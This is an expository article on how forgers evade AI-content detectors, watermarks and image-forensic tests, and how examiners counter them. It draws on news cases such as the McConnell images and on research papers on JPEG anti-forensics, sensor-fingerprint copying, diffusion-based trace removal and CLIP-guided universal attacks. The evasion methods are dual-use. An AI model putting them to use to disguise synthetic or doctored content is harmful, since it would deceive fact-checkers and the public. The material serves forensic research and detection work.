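# Adaptive evasion of AI-content detectors and the lessons of image counter-forensics

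## What detectors look for and what an adaptive forger does

AI-content detection is the attempt to tell whether an AI system produced or altered a text, image or recording by examining the content itself. Most methods rely on traces, the measurable regularities that a camera, an editing step or a generator leaves in the content. Evasion is adaptive when someone who knows or can guess what a test measures changes the content to make the test give the wrong answer. Researchers in digital image forensics have been building tests for tampered photographs for about two decades, since before today's image generators existed, and some of them have also published ways to defeat such tests.

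The forger wants to pass content off as something it is not, usually a fake as real but sometimes the reverse. The examiner has to decide from the content where it came from or what someone did to it.

On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Payne (2026) ran the picture through OpenAI's public checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that Google developed and that OpenAI also embeds in its images. Payne also noted waxy skin and tubes that blended into one another. The watermark had survived screenshots across Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

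Five days later McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility, and social media users called it AI-generated too. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) reports that two forensic teams examined the picture and found no sign of AI, and that neither OpenAI's checking tool nor Google's found a watermark. Matthew Stamm, who led one of the teams, worded the result carefully: "This approach did not find evidence that the image is AI generated." Some of the best support for the photograph came from what it showed rather than from pixel statistics, since the newspaper in McConnell's hand matched that day's *Washington Post* sports page.

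The first picture still carried its watermark, so its maker either did not know about the mark or failed to remove it. The next forger might have read the fact-checks and know which tools the newsroom will use.

### Four tools, and what a negative result means

A passive detector looks for traces that nobody put there on purpose. Many older detectors rely on how a digital camera works, which Böhme and Kirchner (2016) describe stage by stage in *Media Forensics*. Each cell of a camera's sensor measures light of only one colour, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring cells. This creates a regular dependence between pixels, which a pasted-in region often breaks. Small manufacturing variations also make every sensor leave a faint, stable noise pattern in its pictures. By averaging the noise in many photographs from one camera, an examiner can estimate this "fingerprint" and then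 look for places in a suspect image where it is missing. Editing also adds traces. Resizing or rotating an image, for example, makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other in a repeating pattern.

Formally, the examiner tests the hypothesis that an image X comes from the distribution of authentic images, p_a. Nobody knows p_a, so every practical detector tests a few simplified properties of it. Newer detectors learn those properties from examples. Google sells one that analyzes pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies, as InfoQ (2026) reported, and Nvidia offers one for video.

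When a passive detector finds nothing, the image lacks the particular traces the detector measures or has them too faintly to register. That is some evidence that the image is a genuine photograph if the detector is good at catching the generator in question, but almost none if the generator is new. In tests for camera traces, by contrast, a missing trace is the suspicious result, so the forger has to add traces instead of removing them.

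A watermark is a signal that the generator deliberately embeds and a matching verifier can find. At each step, a language model assigns a likelihood to every possible next word or word piece. OpenAI explains that its text watermark makes several adjusted versions of these likelihoods, which average out to the original ones, and uses a secret key to select the version from which the model draws. A detector with the same key then checks whether the text follows the secret pattern more often than chance would allow. SynthID embeds its signal in the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording.

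Finding a watermark is stronger evidence than a passive detector's score, but what it shows is limited. OpenAI says its watermark indicates that an OpenAI tool processed the file, but not how much of the content the tool generated or edited. Watermark checks can also go wrong. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini about an image the White House had posted, and got opposite answers on the first and third attempts. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector.

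An image may lack a detectable watermark because it is a photograph, because compression, cropping or editing removed the signal, or because it came from a generator outside the scheme. The detector that Google opened to everyone on October 7 covers Google's own media and that of partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). In text, the signal is often weak even before anyone tampers with it. In OpenAI's tests, at a setting where 1% of unmarked text sets off the detector, it caught 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, the best and worst of 24 languages before the company strengthened the mark in the weaker ones.

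Signed provenance is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a cryptographic signature. The main standard is Content Credentials, which an industry coalition called C2PA maintains. The examiner's software checks the signature and shows who issued it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives "Info by Google LLC" as an example, and warns that the credentials do not settle whether a file is AI-generated. A screenshot or a file conversion is enough to remove the record, so a newsroom that finds no credentials on a picture from social media learns almost nothing about the picture's origin.

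The fourth tool, an output monitor, belongs to whoever runs the generator, so the newsroom cannot use it. It is a classifier, or a second AI model, that checks an AI system's output and flags anything the operator does not want. An image service might use one to block pictures of living politicians on life support. The monitor tests whether content breaks a rule, whereas the other three tools concern its origin. If the monitor raises no flag, the content may be harmless, or the forger may have found a version that the monitor scores as harmless. A forger who runs a model privately may face no monitor.

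### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

Most detectors give each item a score, and the examiner chooses a threshold t above which an item counts as fake. Two numbers then describe the errors, here in the notation of *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026):

TPR(t) = TP(t) / (TP(t) + FN(t))

FPR(t) = FP(t) / (FP(t) + TN(t))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of fakes flagged and FN the number missed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of genuine items flagged and TN the number let through. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and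 perfect separation gives 1.

AUC is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold, but that also makes it a poor measure for the newsroom. It averages over every threshold, including those at which the detector would flag half of all real photographs as fake, and false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. If the scores of fake and genuine photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, the detection rates are as follows.

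| AUC | Fakes caught at 1% false positives | Fakes caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Real scores can be worse than this. For example, a detector might score 1% of genuine photographs, perhaps heavily retouched portraits, above every fake and rank everything else perfectly. Its AUC would be 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would catch no fakes.

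Some evaluations therefore fix the false positive rate first. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on AI-generated visual misinformation, reports the detection rate with the false positive rate kept at or below a chosen cap. For text, *AEyeDE* (2026) uses a cap of 1%, on the grounds that a false accusation is unacceptable in academic or forensic settings. It also sets the threshold on one body of data and measures performance on another. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* instead reports accuracy at the threshold that best separates real from fake in the evaluation data. A newsroom cannot choose its threshold this way, because it does not yet know which of the pictures it is checking are real.

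A threshold's false positive rate also varies from one set of photographs to another. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested eight visual detectors on the photographs in eight benchmarks, and their average false positive rates ranged from 3.9% to 42.1%. B-Free, one of the better detectors, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the photographs in one benchmark and 9.4% in another.

Commercial tools, too, vary in how often they mistake real photographs for fakes. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five of them on 15 authentic photographs. ScamAI flagged six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT flagged three, AI or Not flagged one, and Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The test is too small to show that Hive and Sightengine rarely make this mistake, since a tool that wrongly flags one real photograph in ten would still flag none of 15 about a fifth of the time. When fakes are rare among the pictures a newsroom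 checks, even a false positive rate of a few percent can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### What counts as an attack

Counter-forensics, or anti-forensics, is the study of how to impede or mislead forensic analysis. Böhme and Kirchner (2012) defined it formally in *Counter-Forensics*. Let decide(I) be the class the examiner's algorithm assigns to an image I. The algorithm is vulnerable if some processing step turns I into an image J for which decide(J) ≠ decide(I), under two constraints. I and J must be semantically equivalent, meaning they depict the same scene about equally well, and the forger must have a non-negligible chance of finding the processing step with feasible computation.

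The definition needs both constraints. Without the first, the forger of the hospital picture would count as defeating the detector by submitting an unrelated photograph. Without the second, every detector that ever errs would count as broken, because there is always some set of pixel changes that would fool it. The definition doesn't specify which class is fake, so it also covers someone who plants one camera's noise pattern in another camera's picture, or a whistle-blower who removes the pattern to stay anonymous.

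The vulnerability is specific to one algorithm. To describe an attack that would work against every possible algorithm, Böhme and Kirchner compare the probability distributions of ordinary and attacked images. If the distributions are identical, no analysis of the image can help the examiner. But neither side knows these distributions, so a forger can never be certain that they match.

They then sort attacks along three lines, the first of which separates robustness from security. Robustness is reliability under legitimate processing, such as the shrinking and compression of pictures on social media. Security is reliability against someone who is deliberately hiding what they did. Missing an image because it has been cropped is a failure of robustness that a forger can exploit without expertise. The European Broadcasting Union's guide to detection tools, EBU (2026), cites a Reuters analysis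 in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI images once they were cropped.

Passive detectors have the same weakness. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) put images through chains of up to five operations, mostly ordinary ones like blurring and recompression, but also some deliberate attacks. On their hardest set, the best conventional detector, used as published, reached an AUC of 0.550, barely better than chance. Across their experiments, much of the loss came from detectors classifying real images as fake after processing. A secure detector must pass such a test, but passing is not enough, because a forger may apply processing that no social network would.

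Crude processing can leave traces that give a forger away. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a judge in a traffic accident case who accepts compressed photographs because they were emailed to the insurer. But if a party claims to be presenting the original raw files, traces of compression are grounds for suspicion.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. Raising an image's contrast stretches its brightness values and rounds them, which leaves telltale gaps and peaks in the count of pixels at each brightness. In a post-processing attack, the forger raises the contrast as usual and then adds noise to fill the gaps. In an integrated attack, the forger adds the noise during the contrast step, before rounding, so the gaps never form. The integrated attack degrades the image less because the unrounded values are still available, but the forger has to control the software that makes the picture. For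 a synthetic photograph, that would mean altering the generator.

Finally, attacks differ in breadth. A targeted attack exploits the weakness of one known algorithm, for instance by smoothing away the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression until one particular measure of blockiness no longer detects them, though another measure may still do so. A universal attack tries to keep as many of the image's statistics plausible as possible, so that it also withstands tests the forger has never seen. Böhme and Kirchner warn that combining all the known targeted attacks does not usually produce a universal one, since each repair can disturb another. Compressing the image heavily, but still plausibly, is an easier alternative for the forger.

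### What the forger can get hold of

How well evasion works depends on the forger's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the forger has the detector and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect its score. Learned detectors are especially vulnerable to this because a neural network can be highly confident in a wrong answer, as Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics*. In a transfer attack, the forger has only a substitute detector and hopes that whatever fools it will also fool the real one. In a query attack, the forger can only submit content to the detector, see the results and adjust.

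All three situations occur in practice. *SynCred-Bench* tested three open-source detectors, which anyone can attack white-box, and three closed commercial services, which a forger could query or attack through a substitute detector. Anyone can query Google's SynthID website, but OpenAI restricts its text detector to institutions it has approved.

Böhme and Kirchner did not expect secrecy to protect passive methods for long, partly because evidence in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would then learn the technique. A watermark's key is easier to keep secret because its owner can publish the method without revealing the key.

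These differences lead to four positions on whether the forger or the examiner has the advantage. The first is that a forger can remove any trace that an examiner knows how to measure. The second is that removing traces is also a form of processing, which leaves its own traces. The third is that a secret key favours the examiner, because the forger cannot see what to remove. The fourth is that examiners cannot rely on catching fakes, so cameras and publishers should sign genuine content instead.

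## The case that any known trace can be removed

The first position rests on how little of an image a detector uses. A one-megapixel colour photograph consists of three million numbers. A typical forensic test reduces them to a single score or a modest set of measurements, then compares the result with what genuine photographs usually produce. An enormous number of different images share any given score, and many of them look the same to a viewer. A forger who knows how the examiner computes the score therefore has many ways to give a fake an ordinary score without visibly changing it. Every practical test simplifies images in some such way, and Böhme and Kirchner argue that the more restricted an examiner's model of photographs is, the easier it is for a forger to satisfy.

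This argument shows that an attack can exist, but not that a forger can find one easily or without spoiling the picture. Evidence that a forger can do this comes from researchers who built attacks on published tests, one test at a time.

### Compression, contrast and resizing

When software saves a photograph as a JPEG, it cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one pattern of light and dark, from coarse to fine. It then divides every coefficient by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 23 becomes 2.3, which the file stores as 2. When a program opens the file, it multiplies the 2 by 10 and gets 20, as it would for any coefficient that started between 15 and 25. A count of how often each value of one coefficient occurs across the picture therefore has peaks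 at 0, ±10, ±20 and so on, with very little in between. In a picture that has never been compressed, the counts fall off smoothly on either side of zero.

A forger who wants to present an edited picture as an untouched original has to fill those gaps. Stamm, Tjoa and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-forensics of JPEG compression*, did so by adding carefully chosen noise to the coefficients. (Matthew Stamm is the researcher whose team examined the McConnell photograph sixteen years later.) The method uses the fact that the coefficients of uncompressed photographs roughly follow a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero:

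f(x) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ|x|)

The forger uses the peaks in the compressed picture to estimate λ, which sets how steeply the curve falls. The forger then replaces each 20 with a random value between 15 and 25, drawn so that the new values follow the curve. If λ is 0.1, about 62% of them fall below 20, where the curve is higher. The coefficient that measures a block's average brightness doesn't follow a Laplace curve, so the forger adds uniform noise to it instead. This doesn't recover the original 23, but the forger only needs plausible values, because the examiner has never seen the original ones.

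Stamm and colleagues tried this on 244 images, against a program that estimates quantization steps and counts an image as previously compressed if any step is larger than 1. After the attack, the program still detected compression in 4% of the images saved at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner point out that the paper gives no detection rate for unattacked images, which they presume was close to 100%, and no false positive rate. Without the false positive rate, the results are hard to interpret. The 4% detection rate at quality 90 means that one attacked image in 25 was still detectable if the program never flags uncompressed images, but it doesn't help an examiner if the program flags 4% of those too.

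JPEG compression also leaves faint edges where the blocks meet. Stamm's group hid these with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, followed by a little random noise. A mild version was enough at quality 70 and above, and a stronger one worked on more heavily compressed pictures, except at quality 10. The group tested the attack against a single measure of blockiness.

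Böhme and Kirchner report that the integrated attack described earlier, by Cao and colleagues (2010), worked even better at hiding traces of contrast enhancement. It adds noise before rounding the brightness values. On a set of 693 photographs, the detector caught every ordinary contrast change when its threshold allowed 10% false positives. When the threshold allowed 5%, it caught none of the attacked images. The attack changed the typical pixel by only about one brightness level out of 255.

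Resizing is harder to hide. Enlarging a picture to 105% of its size turns every 20 pixels in a row into 21. The software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, and the weights repeat every 21 pixels because the old and new grids line up again at that interval. Detectors look for this repetition, which is easy to find because the evidence accumulates over the whole picture.

Kirchner and Böhme's 2008 attack splits the picture into a coarse layer and a layer of fine detail. It resizes the coarse layer normally and then applies a median filter, which disturbs the regular weights. In the detail layer, it shifts the position of each new pixel by a small random amount before averaging, so that no fixed interval remains. Random shifts make sharp edges look ragged, so the attack uses an edge detector to make the shifts smaller there. It then adds the two layers back together.

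In tests on up to 200 images, with the threshold set at 1% false positives, the attack lowered detection rates substantially, but 10 to 20% of the attacked images remained detectable. That is a considerable risk for a forger with a single picture. A forger who has a copy of the detector can reduce the risk by checking the result first and trying again with different random shifts. The authors also suspected that the attack might leave new traces.

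### Camera traces

The attacks described so far remove traces that editing added. To pass a picture off as taken by a particular camera, a forger also has to add that camera's traces. Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues (2007), in *Can we Trust Digital Image Forensics?*, showed how to replace one camera's sensor noise pattern with another's.

The forger first takes a series of pictures in complete darkness and averages them, which gives the constant offset D of every pixel. A second series, of an evenly lit surface, gives each pixel's sensitivity F. For a picture I from camera 1, the forger then computes

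I_clean = (I − D₁) / (α · F₁)

I_fake = α · I_clean · F₂ + D₂

where α keeps the overall brightness unchanged. The first line removes the pattern of camera 1, and the second adds the pattern of camera 2. Both are necessary. If the forger only added the second camera's pattern, a thorough examiner would find two fingerprints in the same picture.

Gloe and colleagues averaged 20 frames of each kind and tested the method on photographs from a Canon S70. After they removed the S70's pattern, the pictures matched its fingerprint hardly better than pictures from unrelated devices did. After they inserted the pattern of a Canon S45, the pictures matched that camera strongly, as real S45 pictures do. Other researchers repeated the attack, including on phone cameras. The attack worked against an early detector that measures simple correlation, but in 2012 Böhme and Kirchner knew of no version adapted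 to the measure that had since replaced it. The full method also requires physical access to both cameras. A forger without the second camera can estimate its pattern from pictures posted online, but is more likely to be discovered if the examiner has the same pictures.

Forgers can also restore the regular dependence between pixels that a camera creates when it fills in missing colours. Kirchner and Böhme found a way to do this while changing the picture as little as possible. In a test on 1,000 images, one threshold perfectly separated the originals from manipulated versions before the attack, but every manipulated image passed after it. However, the repaired images had, on the whole, a cleaner colour pattern and so higher scores than real photographs, probably because a camera goes on processing a picture after filling in the colours and the attack imitated only that one step. An examiner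 who looked for suspiciously high scores as well as low ones could have caught some of them.

Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024), in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, divide the methods for identifying a source camera into those based on sensor noise, deep learning and other image statistics, and list all three as open to attack. They also cite a study which concluded that sensor noise could not identify the camera behind pictures shared on social media, where the platform's own processing damages the noise pattern without any deliberate attack.

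### The competition for the best image model

Each of these attacks succeeded against a particular detector. To succeed against every possible detector, the forger has to match the distribution of genuine images, and Böhme and Kirchner measure how far an attack falls short of that. Let p_a(X) be the probability that a genuine photograph is exactly the image X, and p_f(X) the probability that the forger's procedure produces X. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

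D(p_a, p_f) = Σ p_a(X) · log( p_a(X) / p_f(X) )

The sum runs over all possible images. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely an image is to arise as a genuine photograph and as a product of the attack. D is therefore the average amount of evidence in a genuine photograph that it is genuine. An attack is ε-reliable if D is no larger than ε. At ε = 0, attacked images have the same distribution as genuine photographs, but even a small positive ε limits what any detector can do. For example, if D is 0.1 bits, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs can catch at most about 10% of the attacked ones.

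That limit applies to a single image. Evidence from independent images adds up, so an examiner with fifty pictures from one forger may succeed even if one picture would not be enough. In the sensor noise experiment, the match scores of fake and real S45 pictures were spread somewhat differently, but Böhme and Kirchner note that someone with only a couple of pictures would struggle to use this difference.

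In practice nobody can compute D. Even a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale thumbnail has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with almost ten thousand digits, and no collection of photographs could be large enough to estimate how often each one occurs. In 2012 the forger's distribution was even harder to sample, because a convincing forgery took skilled manual work. Image generators have since made one kind of fake easy to produce in bulk. That helps examiners train detectors on known generators, but the distribution of genuine photographs is still unknown.

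The forger doesn't know the distribution of real photographs either, so an attack works only until examiners improve their tests. This is why Böhme and Kirchner describe the contest as a "competition for the best image model". The side with the more accurate model can exploit what the other side's model leaves out.

The JPEG attack, for example, assumed that image coefficients follow a Laplace curve. Real coefficients do so only approximately, and other researchers soon questioned whether the result was undetectable. In 2013, Fan and colleagues' *JPEG anti-forensics using non-parametric DCT quantization noise estimation and natural image statistics* presented an attack that fills the gaps without assuming any particular curve. It then adjusts the picture to both fit a statistical model of natural images and pass the known detectors.

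Examiners can respond by running more tests at once. Popescu and Farid, early researchers in the field, conjectured that forgers would find it harder to fool every test as the number of tests grew. This is a serious objection to the first position, since repairing one trace can disturb another. The median filter that hides block edges, for instance, might set off a test for median filtering. Böhme and Kirchner thought the conjecture plausible but unproven. They also found it somewhat reassuring that nobody had yet published an attack on detectors based on machine learning.

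### Generative models as general trace removers

*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 attack by Marra and colleagues that gave a forged image the measured features of an untouched one, so that a learned detector classified it as authentic. The attack worked very well when the forger knew the detector exactly, but very badly otherwise. Other researchers looked for more general tools. Some trained neural networks to erase camera traces. Baracchi and colleagues (2021) ran the manipulated image through a real camera's own software, which produces authentic camera traces but requires taking the camera apart.

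Tailanián and colleagues used a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn noise into pictures by practising on pictures to which someone has added noise. After t steps of adding noise, an image x₀ has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

where n is random noise and ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows, so that the picture gradually disappears. The attack adds noise to the forged picture for 40 steps and then has the model remove it. Traces of editing are faint compared with the objects in a picture, so a moderate amount of noise drowns the traces and leaves the objects recognizable. When the model removes the noise, it fills in fine detail of the kind it learned from unaltered photographs. With too few steps the traces survive, and with too many the picture changes visibly.

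In this attack, the forger doesn't need to know which trace the examiner measures. The attack uses a publicly available image model without retraining it, so the forger doesn't need to build one either.

They tested the method with ten detectors on four collections of forged photographs. Most of the forgeries were real photographs in which someone had altered a region, and the detectors had to mark that region. One measure of a detector's success is the overlap between the marked and the altered areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the overlap for TruFor, the strongest detector in most cases, on three of the collections. It leaves out the fourth, on which most of the detectors did poorly even without an attack. For comparison, the tests also included BM3D, a noise-reduction program with no forensic purpose.

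| Collection | No attack | Ordinary noise reduction | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korus | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| FAU | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| COVERAGE | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The diffusion model did the most damage in all three, but by varying margins. On the FAU pictures, plain noise reduction had already destroyed most of what TruFor relied on, so the detector's failure there is due more to poor robustness than to the power of generative models. On the same pictures, the diffusion model reduced the score of ZERO, a detector that looks for the JPEG block grid, from 0.50 to 0.002, but noise reduction alone reduced it to 0.03. The Korus pictures are better evidence for the new method, because noise reduction removed less than a quarter of TruFor's overlap and the diffusion model removed more than half. On COVERAGE, an earlier neural network for erasing camera traces did better than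 the diffusion model on average across detectors.

The detectors were also weak to begin with. On Korus, only TruFor had an overlap above 0.13 before any attack. TruFor, which combines several kinds of clue, still performed acceptably on two of the three collections after the attacks, as Popescu and Farid's conjecture would predict.

*StealthDiffusion* (Zhou, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach from images with one synthetic region to wholly synthetic images, using a diffusion model to evade detectors of diffusion-generated images.

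A forger of radar images doesn't need a learned model, because the recording process is simple enough to simulate. A radar satellite records both the strength and the phase of the returning waves, but most published products contain only the strength, which anyone can edit with ordinary software. Detectors find the edited region because its processing history differs from the rest. *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images* (Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from an original that includes the phase, edits the strength and then simulates the satellite recording the altered scene afresh. The satellite's recording chain behaves approximately like one filter, and the forger can infer its cutoff from the frequencies present in the original image. The attack needs no training data or knowledge of the detector, and in the paper's tests it hid the edits from the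 most advanced radar detectors.

Many detectors build on CLIP, a public model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that reflect their content. The newest general attack, described in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026), exploits this shared base by altering a fake so that its CLIP numbers move towards reference points for authentic images and away from those for forgeries. The forger needs access to CLIP but not to any of the detectors built on it. This weakens the hope that many tests together will be hard to fool, because detectors that share an image model are far from independent.

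The diffusion results don't show how close such attacks come to a divergence of zero. Putting genuine and forged pictures through the same diffusion model would make them harder to tell apart, but the examiner compares the forger's processed picture with photographs that haven't been through the model, and a diffusion model's fine detail may differ measurably from a camera's. Tailanián and colleagues left this question to future work. On the related task of watermark removal, *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that trained detectors could distinguish clean images from the output of all six removers it tested, including one that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

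## The case that removal leaves traces of its own

Examiners built many of their tests on the observation that processing an image leaves traces. The second position is that the processing a forger uses to hide those traces, such as a filter that conceals a JPEG's block edges, leaves traces too. In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics*, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011) measured how much such an attack damages the picture, and found that even a version tuned to be hard to see failed to conceal the forgery completely. They concluded that methods for hiding compression are "bound to leave characteristic traces".

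Published attacks have often matched only the statistics their designers had in mind, which can leave other traces for an examiner to find. This is not inevitable, because an attack whose results had exactly the same distribution as genuine photographs would leave nothing to find. When traces do remain, they can be more incriminating than the ones the forger removed, because people have many innocent reasons to compress a photograph but few to add noise that makes a compressed photograph look uncompressed.

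### How examiners detected the JPEG attack

The attack by Stamm and colleagues adds noise to the coefficients of a compressed picture until the histogram of their values looks smooth again. It handles each coefficient separately, but the coefficients in a real photograph are related. A block that shows grass has large values for many of the fine patterns at once, while a block of clear sky has small values throughout. The block next to a grass block probably shows grass too. Noise that ignores these relations weakens them, both within blocks and between neighbouring ones. Li, Luo and Huang (2012), in *Countering anti-JPEG compression forensics*, used this effect to build a detector whose accuracy reached 99%.

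*Countering JPEG anti-forensics* (Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro, 2011) identified another weakness by compressing the suspect picture again. The attack moves each coefficient only within the range that rounds to the same stored value. If the examiner recompresses the picture with the original quantization step, say 10, the values that the attack spread between 15 and 25 all round back to 20, and the added noise largely disappears. With a step of 7, a 16 becomes 14 and a 24 becomes 21, so some of the noise survives. The examiner recompresses the picture at one quality setting after another and measures how noisy each result is. An abrupt change in noisiness reveals the attack, and the setting at which it occurs indicates the original quality. The method detected 97% of the forged images.

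A later version, in *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013), worked regardless of which quantization steps the original JPEG had used. Its average accuracy was 93%, or more than 99% excluding images that had lost almost nothing in compression. The steps in those images are so small that the attack adds very little noise. Accuracy combines missed forgeries and false alarms, so an examiner can't tell from these figures how many forgeries the test would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

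In *Countering Counter-Forensics*, Lai and Böhme (2011) alternated between detecting the attack and improving it, using two sets of 800 uncompressed greyscale images. The forger has to estimate λ, the steepness of the Laplace curve, by finding the value that makes the observed coefficients most probable. Under heavy compression, every coefficient for one of the fine patterns may round to zero. A steeper curve then always fits better, so there is no best λ. Lai and Böhme built a detector that exploits this failure, then defeated it by repairing the attack with a plausible value in place of the missing estimate. They also found a better detector that caught the repaired attack.

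The better detector uses calibration, a technique from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in ordinary-looking files. An analyst typically crops a few pixels from the edge of the picture to shift the 8-by-8 grid, then repeats the measurement. In a photograph that has never been a JPEG, the position of the grid is arbitrary, so the two results should nearly agree. In an attacked picture they can differ, because both the compression and the added noise followed the original grid.

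Attackers then adapted to the new tests. *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2013) described an attack that fooled the tests for block edges and another advanced detector, and then adjusted the picture further until it also passed the calibrated test. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* sets out a longer procedure. It first smooths the block edges and uses the information this recovers to decide how much noise each part of the picture needs. It then smooths the coefficient counts with as little visible change as possible, and finishes with a second round of edge smoothing and a correction for calibration. The method defeated existing detectors of both JPEG compression and attempts to hide it, with what its authors considered a reasonable loss of quality. Valenzise's group also moved from detection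 to attack. In *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), they added a noise-reduction step to the attack to probe the limits of the new detectors.

The contest over contrast enhancement followed a similar course. Once forgers could hide the gaps and peaks in the brightness counts, examiners turned to second-order statistics, which describe how pairs of pixel values occur together. Ravi, Subramanyam and Emmanuel responded in *ACE* with an attack that changes the contrast without distorting either kind of statistic much. In both contests the first attacks left detectable traces, but examiners could rely on those traces only until forgers learned about them.

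### The triangle test

A forger who wants to frame a stranger usually has to copy the noise pattern of the stranger's camera from photographs the stranger has posted online. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen showed in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* how using these photographs can expose the forgery.

The forger isolates the noise in a photograph by subtracting a denoised copy from it. This leaves the camera's fixed pattern plus random noise unique to that exposure. Averaging over N photographs makes the fixed pattern stand out, but roughly 1/N of each photograph's random noise stays in the average. When the forger adds this average to another picture, they also add a faint copy of the random noise from every photograph used. Genuine pictures from the same camera share the fixed pattern but not the random noise.

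The examiner first estimates the camera's fingerprint K from new photographs, which the forger cannot have used. For each older photograph I that the forger might have copied, the examiner then measures three correlations. They link the noise in I to the fingerprint, the noise in the forged picture J to the fingerprint, and the noise in I to the noise in J. These are the sides of the triangle. If I and J have nothing in common except the fingerprint, the first two correlations predict the third:

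predicted corr(I, J) = corr(I, K) · corr(J, K) · μ / q²

The factor μ corrects for the content of the two pictures, which affects how strongly the fingerprint shows in each part of them. The factor q, which is at most 1, corrects for errors in the examiner's estimate of the fingerprint. For example, if both pictures correlate with the fingerprint at 0.1 and the corrections are small, they should correlate with each other at about 0.01. A clearly higher value suggests the forger used I. Because the prediction is approximate, the examiner also tests it on photographs that the forger certainly did not use, and sets the threshold according to how far their correlations deviate from the prediction.

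Goljan and colleagues planted the fingerprint of a Canon G2 in six pictures taken with a Canon A520, and calibrated the test on 669 innocent photographs. They chose conditions that favoured the forger, including the most accurate method of estimating a fingerprint and a planted pattern no stronger than in real pictures. They also tried a version for an owner who has two or more forgeries but not the copied photographs. Forgeries made with the same stolen fingerprint share its leftover noise, so a second forgery can replace I. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the six pictures, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

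| Photographs the forger averaged | Copied photographs identified | Other forgeries identified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

Detection gets harder as N grows, because each photograph contributes less noise to the average. But even the 20% in the last row could help someone falsely accused, because about 20 of the 100 copied photographs would stand out, whereas a thousand innocent ones would produce about one false match. The owner can also combine the results from many photographs into one test. In an example with N = 100, testing photographs one at a time identified about 48% of the copied ones. When Goljan and colleagues pooled 40 candidates, about half of which the forger had used, the detection rate rose to 99% at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, pooling raised it from 11% to 82%.

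The picture with the lowest rates in the table had an overexposed sky that filled more than a quarter of the frame. Completely white pixels carry no fingerprint, but the prediction treats them as if they did. Goljan and colleagues also expected the one-by-one test to become unreliable if the forger averaged more than about 200 photographs. The test cannot be used if the forger made a single forgery from photographs that the owner doesn't have, for example by borrowing the camera, taking new pictures and deleting them. It also helps an accused photographer much more than a newsroom, which rarely has the camera or the owner's archive. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2017) later presented a method for attacking both the original identification and the test meant to protect it.

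### A colour pattern more regular than a camera's

An attack can also be detectable because it imitates a trace too well. Kirchner and Böhme's synthetic colour-filter pattern, for example, produced unusually high scores. An upper limit on the score would catch some of the repaired pictures, but where their scores overlap with those of genuine photographs, it would also flag some photographs whose patterns are unusually regular.

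The difference shows up in the scores of many images, but in a single example that Böhme and Kirchner display, the frequency spectrum of the repaired picture looks the same as the original's. They also suggest that the forger could respond by blending the repaired picture with the unrepaired one to bring the scores closer to those of real photographs.
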